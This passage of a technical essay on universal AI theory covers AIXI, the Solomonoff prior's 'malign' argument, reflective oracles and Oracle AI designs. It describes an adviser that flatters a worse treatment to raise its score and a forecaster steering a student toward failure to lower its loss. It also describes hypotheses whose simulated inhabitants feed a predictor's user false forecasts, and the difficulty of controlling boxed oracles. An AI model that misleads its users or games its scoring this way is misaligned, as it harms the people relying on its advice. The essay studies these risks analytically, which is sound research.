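Leaving outcomes that the function can't score out of the average is dangerous, because a plan can then raise its average by making its failures too confusing to judge. Scoring them 0 favours familiar plans, which may be what a cautious person wants, but then the function is no longer partial. The agent could also refuse to choose unless one plan is better under every possible scoring, but here no plan meets that test.

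So the idea seems coherent only with an extra rule for the missing scores, and the agent's choices would depend heavily on that rule. A partial function also fails to exclude plan B. It protects the agent only from histories that people know they can't judge, and people who see a clear picture of a healthy patient will be confident in a judgement that is wrong.

### Histories that end

A utility function that scores every infinite history is still incomplete, because ξ_U gives some probability to histories that stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and compare two ways to handle these histories.

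They first require u to be continuous, since otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t for pressing it. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. If u is continuous, an optimal policy exists.

The first way to fill the gap is to treat the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, and to give every finite history its own utility. The second is to treat it as ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and assumes the worst one. The resulting average is a Choquet integral.

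Whether the agent treats the end of a history as death or as ignorance can change which action it prefers. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history first. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the end means death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance about what follows, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 at every step because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3.

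The two methods agree for sums of rewards if 0 is a possible reward and none is negative. With negative rewards they can differ sharply. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found in earlier work that an agent whose rewards are all below zero will seek death if death counts as zero reward. Under the second method, the agent expects the worst possible rewards after the history ends, so it can't avoid negative rewards by ending it.

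Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The second method does have a technical advantage. If u is never negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The first method doesn't guarantee this.

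The agent can't use either method to find out what happens in the world after its history ends. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. The value of the sacrifice depends on whether the person then escapes, which the robot will never observe. A utility function on finite histories can reward the attempt, but must give the same score whether the person lives or dies.

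## Can a perfectly accurate universal distribution mislead its user?

The oracle's answers match ξ_U, but ξ_U can be wrong about the world. Even after a long history, many programs reproduce every percept so far but predict different next ones. ξ_U gives shorter programs more weight, so a false explanation ten bits shorter than the true one gets 99.9% of their combined weight, and the oracle correctly reports the resulting forecast.

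### A machine that favours the wrong explanation

A program's length depends on the universal machine U. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter than a rival on one machine could easily be longer than it on another.

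Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to a forecaster's total loss, but it can make a single forecast arbitrarily bad. Suppose a history h of 1,000 irregular bits will be followed by a 1. A new machine could print h followed by 0 whenever its program starts with 0, and otherwise skip the first bit and behave like U. This machine is universal, yet after h its distribution gives 0 a probability close to 1. When the 1 arrives, it rules out the false program and the forecasts return to those of ξ_U, but the agent may already have acted. Nobody would choose this machine by accident, because its design contains all of h.

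An agent can do much worse than a forecaster. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a universal mixture under which AIXI never explores. They take any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, its reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, where ε is small.

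While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment keeps about 99% of the weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from pressing the right button. If it expects 0.02 from the left button, it will never try the right one, even if the right one would give a reward of 1 every time.

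Leike and Hutter also build a machine on which every action looks equally good to an agent with a horizon of m steps. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and a 1 reverses the agent's action at that step. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, and past percepts contain no information about later reversals, so the agent can't learn which action will have which effect. The construction stops working if the agent looks more than m steps ahead.

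A forecaster avoids both traps because the data arrive whatever it predicts, and every wrong forecast reduces the weight of the hypothesis responsible. An agent that asks the oracle what would follow each action sees only the result of the action it takes, so a false forecast about another action may never be corrected. The hell construction also works for ξ_U, with small changes. The usual remedy is extra exploration. A person with an oracle can always press the other button, but a confident forecast of disaster will discourage them from doing so.

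### Inhabitants of short programs

Even on a sensible machine, some false explanations might have an advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal distribution is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would deliberately steer its forecasts. In Xu's exposition, the argument goes roughly as follows:

- Short programs can contain universes with intelligent inhabitants, since ξ_U ignores running time. Xu guesses 4 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell. He puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000 bytes.
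- The inhabitants can affect what their program prints. Consider a program that simulates our universe and prints, every hour from the year 2100, whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its output by moving iron.
- Some inhabitants will want to do this, because people in other universes may act on the forecasts. They might, for example, get those people to write and run a program that serves the inhabitants' goals.
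- To gain weight, they simulate universes in which people use the universal distribution, and make their own program print what those users observe.
- At a decisive moment, they make it print something false.

These universes don't have to be simple in absolute terms. They only have to compete with the true explanation, which has an expensive part of its own. A program that simulates the user's universe must also specify which of its countless events to print, such as the readings of one camera on one planet. Here is how the two totals might compare, with made-up figures:

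| True explanation | Bits | Manipulating explanation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the user's universe | 200 | Laws and starting conditions of another universe | 300 |
| Location of the camera's record | 300 | Location of the output | 150 |
| | | Inhabitants decide to manipulate (1 in 1,000) | 10 |
| | | They choose this user (1 in a billion) | 30 |
| **Total** | **500** | **Total** | **490** |

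The manipulating program saves bits because it doesn't contain the camera's location. Its inhabitants find the camera themselves by searching simulated universes for people who use the universal distribution to make important decisions. Xu guesses that they could focus on the one in a million to one in a billion universal machines on which their own universe has a short program, and on one in 1,000 decisions. Concentrating their efforts this way would save 30 to 40 bits.

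A program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. It would be longer if it contained the switch, but here the inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves, so the program needs no extra code for it.

### One false forecast

With totals of 500 and 490 bits, the manipulating explanation starts with odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The odds don't change while it forecasts as well as the true one, however much data arrives. Suppose that on a decisive question the true explanation is certain of the right answer, and the inhabitants arrange a 99% probability for a wrong one:

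- The oracle gives the right answer a probability of about 1.1%.
- When the right answer arrives, the manipulating explanation loses about 6.6 bits, and its lead falls to about 10 to 1.
- If the inhabitants do the same again, the oracle gives the right answer a probability of about 10%. After that, the true explanation leads by about 10 to 1.

So the inhabitants can sacrifice about 10 bits of accuracy before the true hypothesis has as much weight as theirs. This is well within the prediction guarantee, which allows a total extra loss of 347 units for a 500-bit world. The first false forecast adds about 4.5 units of loss, and the guarantee doesn't prevent that forecast from being about the question that matters most.

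Two commenters on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, disagree about whether the distribution can mislead its user. One relies on the bound on total error. The other replies that a hypothesis containing an agent can predict well for as long as that agent likes, or give false forecasts only about actions the user is unlikely to take. If a false forecast of disaster after action B persuades the user to take action A instead, no percept will ever test the forecast, so the hypothesis loses no weight for making it.

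### Could the inhabitants control the output?

Cohen disputes the argument in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In his model, a program's inhabitants can't read the tape on which it writes its output. For every program that writes 1 in some situation, an equally probable one writes 0, so the inhabitants can't tell how their behaviour affects the output.

Christiano replies that the inhabitants are trying to print the user's whole history followed by a false forecast, not just a single bit. If they have the code backwards, their program prints the whole history inverted, so it is ruled out by the user's data and doesn't produce the opposite forecast. The true explanation has the same difficulty, because a rule for reading the camera could also swap 0 and 1. The inhabitants can also try many outputs at once, such as by arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a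 pattern or building vast numbers of cameras. This answers the point about reversed bits, but it doesn't establish how many bits are needed to specify an output the inhabitants can control.

Cohen's other objection is stronger. The inhabitants' advantage comes from concentrating on data that people use for important decisions, and a program could do that without them. It could simply pick out such data streams and print one of them, with nobody inside who wants to falsify it. Cohen estimates that this program needs about 30 bits. He puts the manipulating version at 96:

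- 18 for a universe where intelligent life emerges
- 18 for output that hasn't begun before they can influence it
- 40 for guessing correctly how to control the output
- 15 for deciding to imitate important data streams
- 5 for deciding to falsify them

During the discussion he lowers the 40 to 25, which still leaves the honest program 51 bits ahead. But his ranges are wide. His estimate for controlling the output originally ran from 18 to 150.

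Christiano thinks it is easier to specify some pattern that a civilisation could deliberately produce than to specify "data that matters to someone's decision". He also notes that the last two figures imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to manipulate forecasts, which he finds surprisingly low but not indefensible. In the table above, changing one in 1,000 to one in a million would add 10 bits and remove the whole lead. Neither of them has a way to measure these quantities, so we can't tell from the argument which kind of program has more weight.

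The inhabitants might not need to put many resources into the attempt. If the manipulating explanations have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, they have 99.9% of the combined weight. If the inhabitants toss a coin to decide whether to try, that share falls only to 99.8%. But this assumes that the manipulating explanations start with far more weight than the true one.

### Simulating someone who has the oracle

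The inhabitants also need computing power to simulate other universes, and they might prefer to use it for something else. Xu replies that the computing power required is roughly fixed while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Rivals with opposite aims might cancel each other out, but because weight falls exponentially with program length, a single simple universe could outweigh the rest. Even 100 equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1%, so that on average one of them acts.

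The blogger nostalgebraist raises a deeper difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The inhabitants can influence ξ_U, but they live in a computable universe and ξ_U is uncomputable, so they can't simulate its users to work out what they will do. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs and give little weight to a slow one that simulates a whole universe and then other universes inside it. The inhabitants therefore can't influence the people who use such a method.

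A commenter answers that people can often predict a system without running a copy of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without building a second government. In reply, nostalgebraist says that a small departure from an idealisation can change the whole result. A thin layer of slow air around an aircraft wing takes up almost no space, but a theory that leaves it out predicts the wrong forces on the wing.

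The strength of this objection depends on when the agent queries the oracle. Before the first query, the agent's history can come from an ordinary computable world, which the inhabitants can simulate exactly. They need to guess only that a query is coming and which answer would serve them. Once the agent has acted on the oracle's answers, its history depends on uncomputable numbers, so the inhabitants can no longer simulate it exactly. If the argument works at all, an important first query is therefore more vulnerable than later ones.

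### Probabilities and what is at stake

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the worry about misleading predictions does not depend on the universal distribution. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that has to predict whether humanity's president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. War would turn out better for the humans. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute, so it is probably in one, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. Such simulators would show it an approving president if it advised giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, so the humans give in and lose territory.

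Matolcsi attributes the problem to the question the humans asked. They asked for a probability, but a decision should also depend on how much is at stake in each case. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the situation is a simulation where giving in gains 1 unit, and a 0.1% chance that it is real and war gains a million units. Giving in then has an expected value of about 1 unit, and war about 1,000. Weighing the stakes would also protect Wyeth's agent, but only if the agent also had a separate simulator for each environment, to show which part of a forecast comes from which kind of world.

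Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, also expects the problem to arise outside Solomonoff's method, in any sufficiently powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly predict its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain why it sees through a particular camera and not from somewhere else, and "someone is simulating this camera" is a short explanation. One objection is that humans rarely let such abstract arguments override what is in front of them. Kosoy answers that people do act strangely when they believe a god will reward or punish them.

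### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if ξ_U gave significant weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, its users should too, so there was no manipulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he partly gave this up. ξ_U is not built on the assumption that its data come from a person or robot trying to predict something. Under ξ_U, a camera on an inhabited planet is one possible source among many, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. People know that anyone making a forecast about the universe is part of the universe. Hypotheses in ξ_U need extra bits to encode that information, but those that describe a universe full of intelligent manipulators need fewer, because such a universe already supplies much of it.

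Wyeth still doubts that the manipulators would win. To succeed, they must live in a simple universe where intelligent life evolves early enough that specifying the time doesn't take too many bits. They must also have enormous computing power and coordinate with any rivals. Finally, they must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. He concludes that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

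This judgement is reasonable, but it rests on the same kind of guesswork as the original argument. In the made-up table, an error of ten bits in any row decides the outcome, and nobody can estimate these rows that precisely. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Wyeth gave the idea a more limited role. If a malign hypothesis starts with too much weight, AIXI might keep a badly wrong belief about how it earns rewards, and exploration might not correct it. To an outside observer, the agent would look as if training had given it the wrong goal.

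### Simple stretches of a complicated world

So far the true explanation has covered the agent's whole world, but many questions concern only a small part of it. In August 2025, Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, asked how well universal predictors use specialists. A sleeping expert is a prediction rule that applies only at certain times, such as a rule for a video game that makes no predictions when nobody is playing. Ideally, a universal predictor's loss would exceed that of the best sequence of experts by no more than the number of bits needed to describe the experts and the times they take over.

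ξ_U manages part of this. Suppose the true world takes 500 bits to describe, but for its first million symbols it behaves exactly like a model of 120 bits. Then the expected extra loss over those million symbols is at most about 120 bits, not 500. In that stretch a manipulating explanation of 490 bits has almost no influence, because the simple model has 2^370 times its weight. An agent can therefore lower the risk by asking about something self-contained and simple, with a history that doesn't include its whole life.

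The bound also covers a series of such models. Three models of 100 bits each, with switching times that take 40 bits to describe, give a total of about 340 bits. But for ξ_U, Chiang and Wyeth prove this only when the stretches are independent, so that each expert predicts without using anything from before its own stretch, like a doctor who takes over a patient without the patient's history. With reflective oracles, each expert can use the whole preceding sequence. Chiang and Wyeth don't prove that ξ_U can't match such experts, but they expect it to fail when the switching goes on forever, because of the negative results in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*.

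### More data, a speed penalty, or a second machine

More data removes explanations that are wrong by accident, and trying new actions can expose a false forecast of hell. Neither helps much against inhabitants who predict everything correctly until the decisive moment, and test questions don't help if the inhabitants can recognise them. But Wyeth thinks a user who sees no interference slowly learns that none is coming. A moment worth interfering with should be easy to describe, and fewer than 2^20 moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so such moments become rarer over time. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, objects that the simulators could stop the simulations in which they had interfered and start new ones from an untouched copy, so their total weight would not decline.

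A speed penalty adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the manipulating universe needs 2^300 steps and the user's universe needs 2^250, their totals change from 490 and 500 bits to 790 and 750, which favors the true explanation by 40 bits. But the true explanation is also very slow if it simulates a whole universe, so both could lose to a faster program that nobody understands. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program can search for and run another program, which might have its own aims. A speed penalty would also make the oracle much less useful for slow computations such as hard Go positions.

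Checking the forecast on several universal machines would require an oracle for each, but only one extra query per machine. If the forecasts disagree, the agent knows that the answer depends on the choice of machine. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if the manipulators' universe has the same laws of physics as the agent's. Those laws add the same number of bits to both explanations on any machine, so changing the machine doesn't affect that part of the comparison.

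Xu suggests choosing the machine at random, for example from very precise historical data, so that the manipulators can't prepare for it. If they then had to cover a million times as many users, the last row of the table would rise from 30 bits to 50, and they would trail the truth by 10 bits. This works only if simulating history that precisely would take them too much computation, and if manipulators in different universes can't divide the machines among themselves.

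## Do the predictions stay accurate when someone acts on them?

The prediction guarantee covers only histories that some program, perhaps using coin tosses, could have generated. A world of weather and people may well meet this condition. It may no longer meet it once someone in it acts on the oracle's answers, because no program can compute those answers. Joint AIXI had this problem, and it can affect any user of the oracle.

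### A user who does the opposite

Suppose a contrarian writes a sequence of bits. Before each bit, they ask the oracle for the probability that the next bit is 1, then write 1 if the answer is below one half and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that the answers are exact.

- If ξ_U gives 1 a probability below one half, the contrarian writes 1.
- If ξ_U gives 1 a probability of at least one half, the contrarian writes 0. The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, so 0 had a probability of at most one half.

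Either way, the bit that appears had a probability of at most one half. The oracle's log loss is therefore at least one bit at every step, and ξ_U gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). Someone who knew the contrarian's rule and had the same oracle would predict every bit correctly, so the gap between the oracle's total loss and that of the best forecast grows without limit. If the oracle's probabilities are rounded with a tolerance of 0.001, the loss is still at least 0.997 bits per step.

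The earlier proof that no program can compute ξ_U used the same rule. Here the contrarian has an oracle, so it follows only that no program can print the sequence. Dominance applies only to computable processes, so this sequence doesn't violate it.

The oracle's forecasts approach 50:50, however, rather than becoming confidently wrong. This happens even though the contrarian's rule and the oracle together determine every bit. ξ_U loses at least one bit at every step. A fair coin is one of the hypotheses in ξ_U and loses exactly one bit per step, so the total loss of ξ_U exceeds one bit per step by at most a constant. The excess at each step must therefore shrink to zero, which means the forecasts approach 50:50. Without the oracle, the sequence is as hard to compress as a record of coin tosses. No program shorter than t bits can print the first t bits, because a program of ℓ bits would by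 itself give them a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), and their probability is at most 2^(−t).

### What an ordinary user can expect

Most users want the oracle to be right, and most consult it only occasionally. For them, dominance still bounds the prediction error, and the bound depends on how much information from the oracle reaches the world.

Suppose a program of K bits could simulate the user and the world, given the oracle's answers. In any history, the answers that the user acted on form a finite list of s bits. A program that contains this list can generate that history without the oracle, with the same probability as the real process. ξ_U includes this longer program, so ξ_U's total extra loss is at most about K + s bits, plus a few to mark where the list ends. If a user asks 200 questions and only acts on whether each answer is above one half, s is 200. The contrarian adds one bit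 to both the list and the oracle's loss at every step, so in general the bound can't be much tighter.

An extra loss of 200 bits is small over a history of millions of symbols, but it still allows the oracle to favour the wrong answer in all 200 decisions. The extra loss may be lower in practice. If the oracle's forecasts of rain are nearly always close to 0% or 100%, a simple weather model might lead the user to carry an umbrella on almost the same days. A short program could then reproduce most of the list of decisions.

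Nobody seems to have proved that the forecasts converge when a sensible user keeps asking for them indefinitely in a partly random world. Wyeth and Hutter's result for normalised forecasts holds even for a contrarian user, but it covers only percepts from deterministic environments, not the user's own actions.

### An oracle that can predict its own users

A stronger oracle of the usual kind has the same weakness. For example, a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, machines that consult a halting oracle.

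*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If each runs the other's code to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They also can't both foresee a definite result, because the player who was going to lose would switch.

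A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Each question is whether a given machine M returns 1 with probability greater than a given number p. M can toss coins and consult the same oracle. If M always returns an answer, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any odds.

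A contrarian machine asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If its probability of returning 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the machine would always return 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no, and the machine would always return 1. Only a probability of exactly one half is consistent, and the oracle produces it by answering with a fair coin toss. If the machine uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and the machine returns 1 the other 30% of the time.

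A forecast of 50% for the first machine is now correct, because the machine's next bit is random. With the oracle for ξ_U, the contrarian's next bit was fixed, and the forecast failed to predict it.

Some machines run forever without returning anything. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 30%, returns 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise never stops. The oracle divides the remaining 20% between 1 and 0, so it answers as if the probability of 1 were some number between 30% and 50%. The definition doesn't determine which number.

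The oracle's answers must be consistent for all machines at once, which is hard to achieve because each machine's behaviour can depend on the answers about the others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. For suitable finite sets of questions, they turn the problem into a game and take the oracle's answers from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

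### Approximating a reflective oracle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm numbers all possible questions and searches as follows:

- At stage k, guess the probability of "yes" for each of the first k questions, as a multiple of 2^(−k).
- Run the machines in those questions for k steps with the guessed answers. Stop any machine that asks a later question.
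- Reject the guess if it already breaks a rule, for example if a machine returns 1 with a probability above p but the guess for that question isn't a certain "yes".
- If the guess passes, refine it at the next stage. If no refinement passes, go back and try another guess.

Each stage has only finitely many guesses, and a true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, would pass every check. The search therefore returns to each stage only finitely often, and the guesses converge to a reflective oracle. As with ξ_U's forecasts, nothing indicates when the guesses are close.

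A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use the halting answers to compute how the oracle would answer a question about that machine, without asking that question, and then do the opposite with certainty. The oracle couldn't prevent this by randomising its answers, because the machine would act on the computed probability, not on a random reply. The oracle for ξ_U can settle halting questions if the user waits long enough. A reflective oracle is weaker in that respect, but its answers stay correct when its users act on them.

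### A prior that includes agents like oneself

*Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* notes that AIXI's beliefs can't represent a copy of AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) defines a universal mixture over machines that can consult the oracle. A machine with the oracle can also compute this mixture, so the predictor belongs to the class it predicts. Its forecasts converge to the truth in every world that such a machine can generate, including worlds that contain the contrarian or other users of the oracle. The paper adds that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems that predict one another will have to cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts.

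Game theorists had been looking for a class like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if all players give some positive probability to what the others actually do, and respond as well as they can, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They called this probability a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet, because the best response to a class of strategies often lies outside the class.

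Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their set of strategies contains "cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever" for every t, together with the one that never defects first. Each of these strategies has a best response in the same set. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer always in the set.

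The class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle doesn't have this problem. It contains every computable strategy, and also a best response to any reasonable beliefs about the class. Finding that response takes little computation. Suppose actions A and B have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that returns 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. A "yes" means A is better. The agent doesn't need to know the two utilities, because the machine's description specifies how to calculate them, and the agent never runs the machine.

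An agent with four actions needs three such comparisons, whatever the horizon, whereas exact expectimax with the oracle for ξ_U needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the horizon. If two actions are equally good, the oracle may choose between them at random, which is how players of matching pennies show heads half the time.

These players still need to know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules and whose priors predict zero reward forever if they change their habits. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time, but could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's next coin. If both players used Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs, they would explore enough to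 avoid this. Leike and colleagues prove that such players approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

In 2025 Wyeth and colleagues completed a proof that the 2016 paper had only outlined, for players who know the game and maximise expected utility. They also showed that the players don't need to know that the others reason in the same way. The result is surprising because the equilibrium may require random play, while a player who maximises expected utility never has a reason to randomise. They extended reflective oracles from bits to any finite alphabet, and these oracles can still be limit-computable. But all the players have to share one oracle, which is a strong assumption about rivals.

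### An oracle for a mixture that uses the oracle

In Wyeth's thought experiment, the agent asks for the forecasts of a universal mixture rather than about individual machines. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues define an oracle that is closer to this. Each question is whether ρ(b | h) is greater than p, for a history h, a bit b and a number p. Here ρ is a universal mixture over machines that can consult this same oracle. The definition is circular, because the answers depend on ρ and ρ depends on how the machines react to the answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but they leave open whether there is only one.

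The agent can find a probability by repeated halving. It asks whether ρ(b | h) is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide, and twenty to one about 0.000001 wide. The search still works when an answer is random, because the oracle randomises only when the true value is exactly p, and p is then an endpoint of whichever half the agent keeps. The number of questions needed for a longer continuation depends only on its length and the desired precision.

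Unlike a reflective oracle, this one leaves the probability of machines that never answer out of the mixture, as ξ_U does. But everyone who uses it must have the same prior, and each machine in the mixture must compute, without the oracle, a limit on its questions before each bit it writes. This rules out exact planning over an unlimited future. This matters little for Wyeth's agent, which has a small budget of questions anyway. If the rest of the world is computable, the agent and its world together are one of the hypotheses in ρ, and the forecasts converge.

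Accurate forecasts of what happens don't guarantee good choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to make the choices that are best by its own beliefs. The result covers Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that such failures occur only in exotic hypothesis classes. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid this failure.

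### Forecasts that make themselves true

Consistency also doesn't determine which forecast the user gets. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove in *Reflective Oracles* that every equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. So one oracle leads both drivers to keep left, another leads both to keep right, and both oracles predict correctly.

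A single user can face the same ambiguity. Suppose a student asks for the probability that she will pass an exam. If the answer is below 50%, she gives up and passes with probability 5%. Otherwise she studies and passes with probability 80%. A forecast of either 5% or 80% would then be correct. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because it would make her give up.

A forecaster trained to minimise its log loss would have a reason to answer 5% rather than 80%. Near-certain failure is easier to predict, so its expected loss would be about 0.29 bits instead of 0.72. The oracle for ξ_U has no such incentive, because the definition of ξ_U fixes its answers. But that definition doesn't require the answer to be either 5% or 80%.

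If the student takes an exam every month, the early forecasts can determine how she does later. If they start at 40%, she gives up and mostly fails, and her record lowers later forecasts towards 5%. If they start at 60%, she studies and mostly passes, and later forecasts rise towards 80%. When the history is short, the forecast can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. Two oracles with different machines could therefore lead the same student to opposite results, and both would be accurate in the long run.

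Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, so that a published forecast f leads to a jam with probability 0.9 − 0.8f. A forecast of 90% then leads to a jam only 18% of the time, and a forecast of 10% leads to one 82% of the time. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting probability. Whenever the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is accurate. When the response jumps at a threshold, as the contrarian's does, there may be no accurate forecast unless the answer can be random.

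The student can avoid the loop by adding "studies" to the history and asking for the probability of passing, then doing the same with "gives up" instead. The answers should be close to 80% and 5%, and reading them doesn't change either one. The oracle may still treat her action as evidence about what kind of student she is, as it did with the mushroom eaters. This method also doesn't help when the forecast affects other people, as with the bridge.

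### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the counterfactual oracle for forecasters trained to score well. After the forecaster answers, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. The forecaster gets a score only when this happens. An erased answer can't influence the result, so the forecaster does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by steering the student towards failure.

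The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has read it. If the student would have a 45% chance of passing without a forecast, the forecast is 45%. She reads this and gives up, and her chance of passing drops to 5%. The method works better when people want to know what will happen if they get no warning. An engineer who reads that a dam has a 70% chance of failing can repair it, and the forecast is useful even if the dam then holds.

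Scoring is also slow. If the random event erases 1% of the answers, the forecaster has to be asked about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Each erasure leaves the users without an answer, sometimes when they most need one. If they exempt their most important questions, the forecaster never gets a score on questions of that kind.

The oracle for ξ_U doesn't learn from scores, so this rule wouldn't change its answers. A user could instead add a note to the history that the next answer will be erased unread, before asking for the forecast. The oracle can interpret the note properly only if the history contains enough cases where an answer really was erased. The user must then work out separately how reading the forecast will change what happens.

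## Does the oracle make pursuing goals safer, or move the danger?

The definition of ξ_U fixes every answer in advance, so the oracle does not aim at any result in the world. Researchers who hoped to build safe question-answering systems could not assume this. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and found that even an Oracle AI would be hard to control. Wyeth avoids this problem by assuming a correct predictor. The remaining danger comes from people who use the oracle to pursue their own goals.

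### Prediction with people in charge

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, and that a system that only calculates has no reason to trick anyone.

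An adviser rewarded for results would have a reason to mislead its client. Suppose treatment X cures 60% of the patients who take it, and an honest description persuades half of them to do so. Treatment Y cures 40%, but a flattering description persuades 90%. Recommending X cures 30% of all patients and recommending Y cures 36%, so the adviser recommends Y and flatters it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes scoring advice by what happens if the client follows it. X then scores 60% and Y scores 40%, however persuasive the descriptions are. Wyeth's agent gets this kind of advice when it adds each action to the history and asks the oracle what follows, although treating its own action as evidence introduces errors.

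Drexler's larger proposal is to replace the single all-purpose agent with many AI services that each do a bounded task. In engineering, one service would turn a conversation into a specification, others would generate, simulate and score designs, and people would choose among options with different costs and risks. He also warns that competition could favour services whose advice is appealing rather than good.

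The "cyborgism" that Wyeth mentions is a 2023 proposal for using language models in alignment research. The model writes several continuations of a text, and a person keeps one and asks for more. A person who keeps one of 16 continuations ten times reads 160 passages and makes choices that specify 40 bits. The model is meant to supply the thoughts, with only the person's preferences steering them. Critics answer that the model also steers the thoughts, because it determines which continuations the person sees.

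The method would work when the person uses the oracle to draft ideas, but it is risky when they use it to predict events. If they keep the branch in which a medical trial succeeds, they may be choosing a plan that succeeded there by luck, which is the mistake the mushroom eaters' records encouraged.

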